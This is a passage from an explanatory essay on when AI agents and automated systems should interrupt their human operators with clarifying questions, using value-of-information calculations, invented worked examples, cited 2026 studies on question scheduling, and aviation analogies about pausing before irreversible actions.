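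Workload affects both how disruptive a question is and how valuable it is. An interruption is more disruptive if the operator has to rebuild a train of thought afterwards. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did the task, and work by Mark and colleagues that measured how hard it is to recover from a badly timed one. A busy operator may also write vaguer requests and notice errors later, which makes a question more valuable, but may answer it in a hurry, which makes it less valuable.

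| Invented situation | Chance of misreading | Cost of error | Chance the answer corrects it | Benefit | Cost of interrupting | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has time | 10% | 60 min | 0.5 | 3 min | 2 min | Yes |
| Operator is in the middle of another task | 10% | 60 min | 0.5 | 3 min | 10 min | No |
| Also, the request is vague and an error would surface late | 20% | 120 min | 0.5 | 12 min | 10 min | Yes |
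| Also, the operator answers without reading closely | 20% | 120 min | 0.2 | 4.8 min | 10 min | No |

High workload alone is therefore no reason to stop asking the operator questions. It could make a question more valuable while making the operator less able to answer it well.

Decision theorists use a more general version of the rule, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. The model assigns probabilities $b$ to what the user might want and calculates $V(b)$, the expected value of its best action. It then imagines each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$, updates its probabilities to $b_y$ and calculates

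$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The model subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each possible question, then asks the one that scores highest, or acts if none scores above zero. Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. They set the penalty themselves, so the tests do not show whether the method would suit a person whose workload changes from minute to minute.

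*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison, but one of its tests measures the burden of a message by its length, with no penalty up to 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Even a short question can be a heavy burden on a pilot who is about to land. In one version of this test, the user also corrects any answer that misses the point. With such a user, an agent can often act first and be corrected later, but nobody makes that correction when a divergence goes unnoticed.

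The wording of a question matters as much as the decision to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no value as information if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its next actions. "Should I paginate the memes?" fails this test because the developer would say yes to either meaning of "paginate". The answer to "Do you want page buttons?" would show which meaning the developer intends.

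A more basic weakness is that the rule relies on the agent's own estimate of the chance that it has misread the request. If the true chance is 10% but the agent puts it at 1%, it calculates a benefit of 0.3 minutes instead of 3 and doesn't ask. If numbered pages never occur to it as a possible meaning, the estimate is zero. The rule can help an agent decide which of its doubts are worth raising, so it doesn't help when the agent is confident in a wrong interpretation.

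### When checks use up attention

The main objection to all these remedies is that they take up attention that is already short. If a developer supervises six agents, and each asks three questions a day that take ten minutes to answer, the developer spends three hours a day answering questions, even if each question is worthwhile on its own. People may respond by skimming the questions or ignoring the system. Matthews and colleagues note that operators commonly resolve conflict with automation by neglecting it and relying on their own judgment, which means they lose whatever the machine was right about.

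One reply is that questions can be better timed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can search records for information it lacks or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also leave a question for the person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. If the agent finds the information before the person answers, it withdraws the question.

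The value of searching again falls with each failure. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the records contain the answer and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p_0\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p_0+p_0\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. An agent with nothing else to do should eventually stop searching and ask. An agent with other work can be better off asking earlier, because it loses no time waiting.

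Wang and colleagues also show that no fixed agent-by-agent ranking of questions is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. Their method, which estimates how much each task in a pair delays the other, cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules in 864 simulated cases. But the model assumes that each agent knows what information it lacks, so the savings come from better scheduling of questions the agents already know to ask. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, though a heavy workload might lead to hurried answers.

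Another reply is to make fewer but more diagnostic checks. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a misreading that would waste 60 minutes. Ten routine requests for approval, each taking half a minute and with a 0.05 chance of exposing the misreading, take five minutes in total. Together they have at most about a 0.4 chance of exposing it, so they save an average of at most 2.4 minutes. One well-chosen question that takes two minutes and has a 0.5 chance of correcting the misreading saves an average of three minutes. Choosing that question is difficult because it requires some idea of how the frames might differ. Formal comparison before use can supply this for autopilots, and records of past misunderstandings might do so for coding agents.

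Designers can also have agents pause only before actions that are hard to undo. If an agent is about to delete a database, even a 2% chance of a misreading that would waste ten hours justifies a question. If the answer has a 0.8 chance of preventing the error, the expected benefit is $0.02 \times 600 \times 0.8 = 9.6$ minutes. A pause before opening a file would rarely save as much time. This approach works less well when harm builds up over many small steps, because no single step seems to call for a pause.

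An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but the rule that crews must abandon an unstable approach works like a pause before an irreversible action. Crews usually continue the approach anyway. Software can enforce a pause by refusing to act without approval, but the person may still approve without thinking.

Once an operator has noticed a divergence, the first step in repairing it is often to return to a safe state and look for the cause later. The crews who recovered from the premature "RETARD" on other 737s disconnected the autothrottle and flew by hand, which they could do without first diagnosing the altimeter. Similarly, a developer can stop an agent and restore the last working version of the code before investigating what went wrong.

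The operator still has to find the cause eventually, or the same mismatch may return. Jain and colleagues suggest that the two sides restate their goals or constraints if they differ over those, look for evidence that would settle the matter if they differ over what is happening, and agree on a rule if they differ over how much evidence is enough or who decides. With a language model, a correction late in the conversation may not be enough, because models can keep relying on their own early answers. Starting a new session with the corrected request may be safer, though writing the request out in full takes time.
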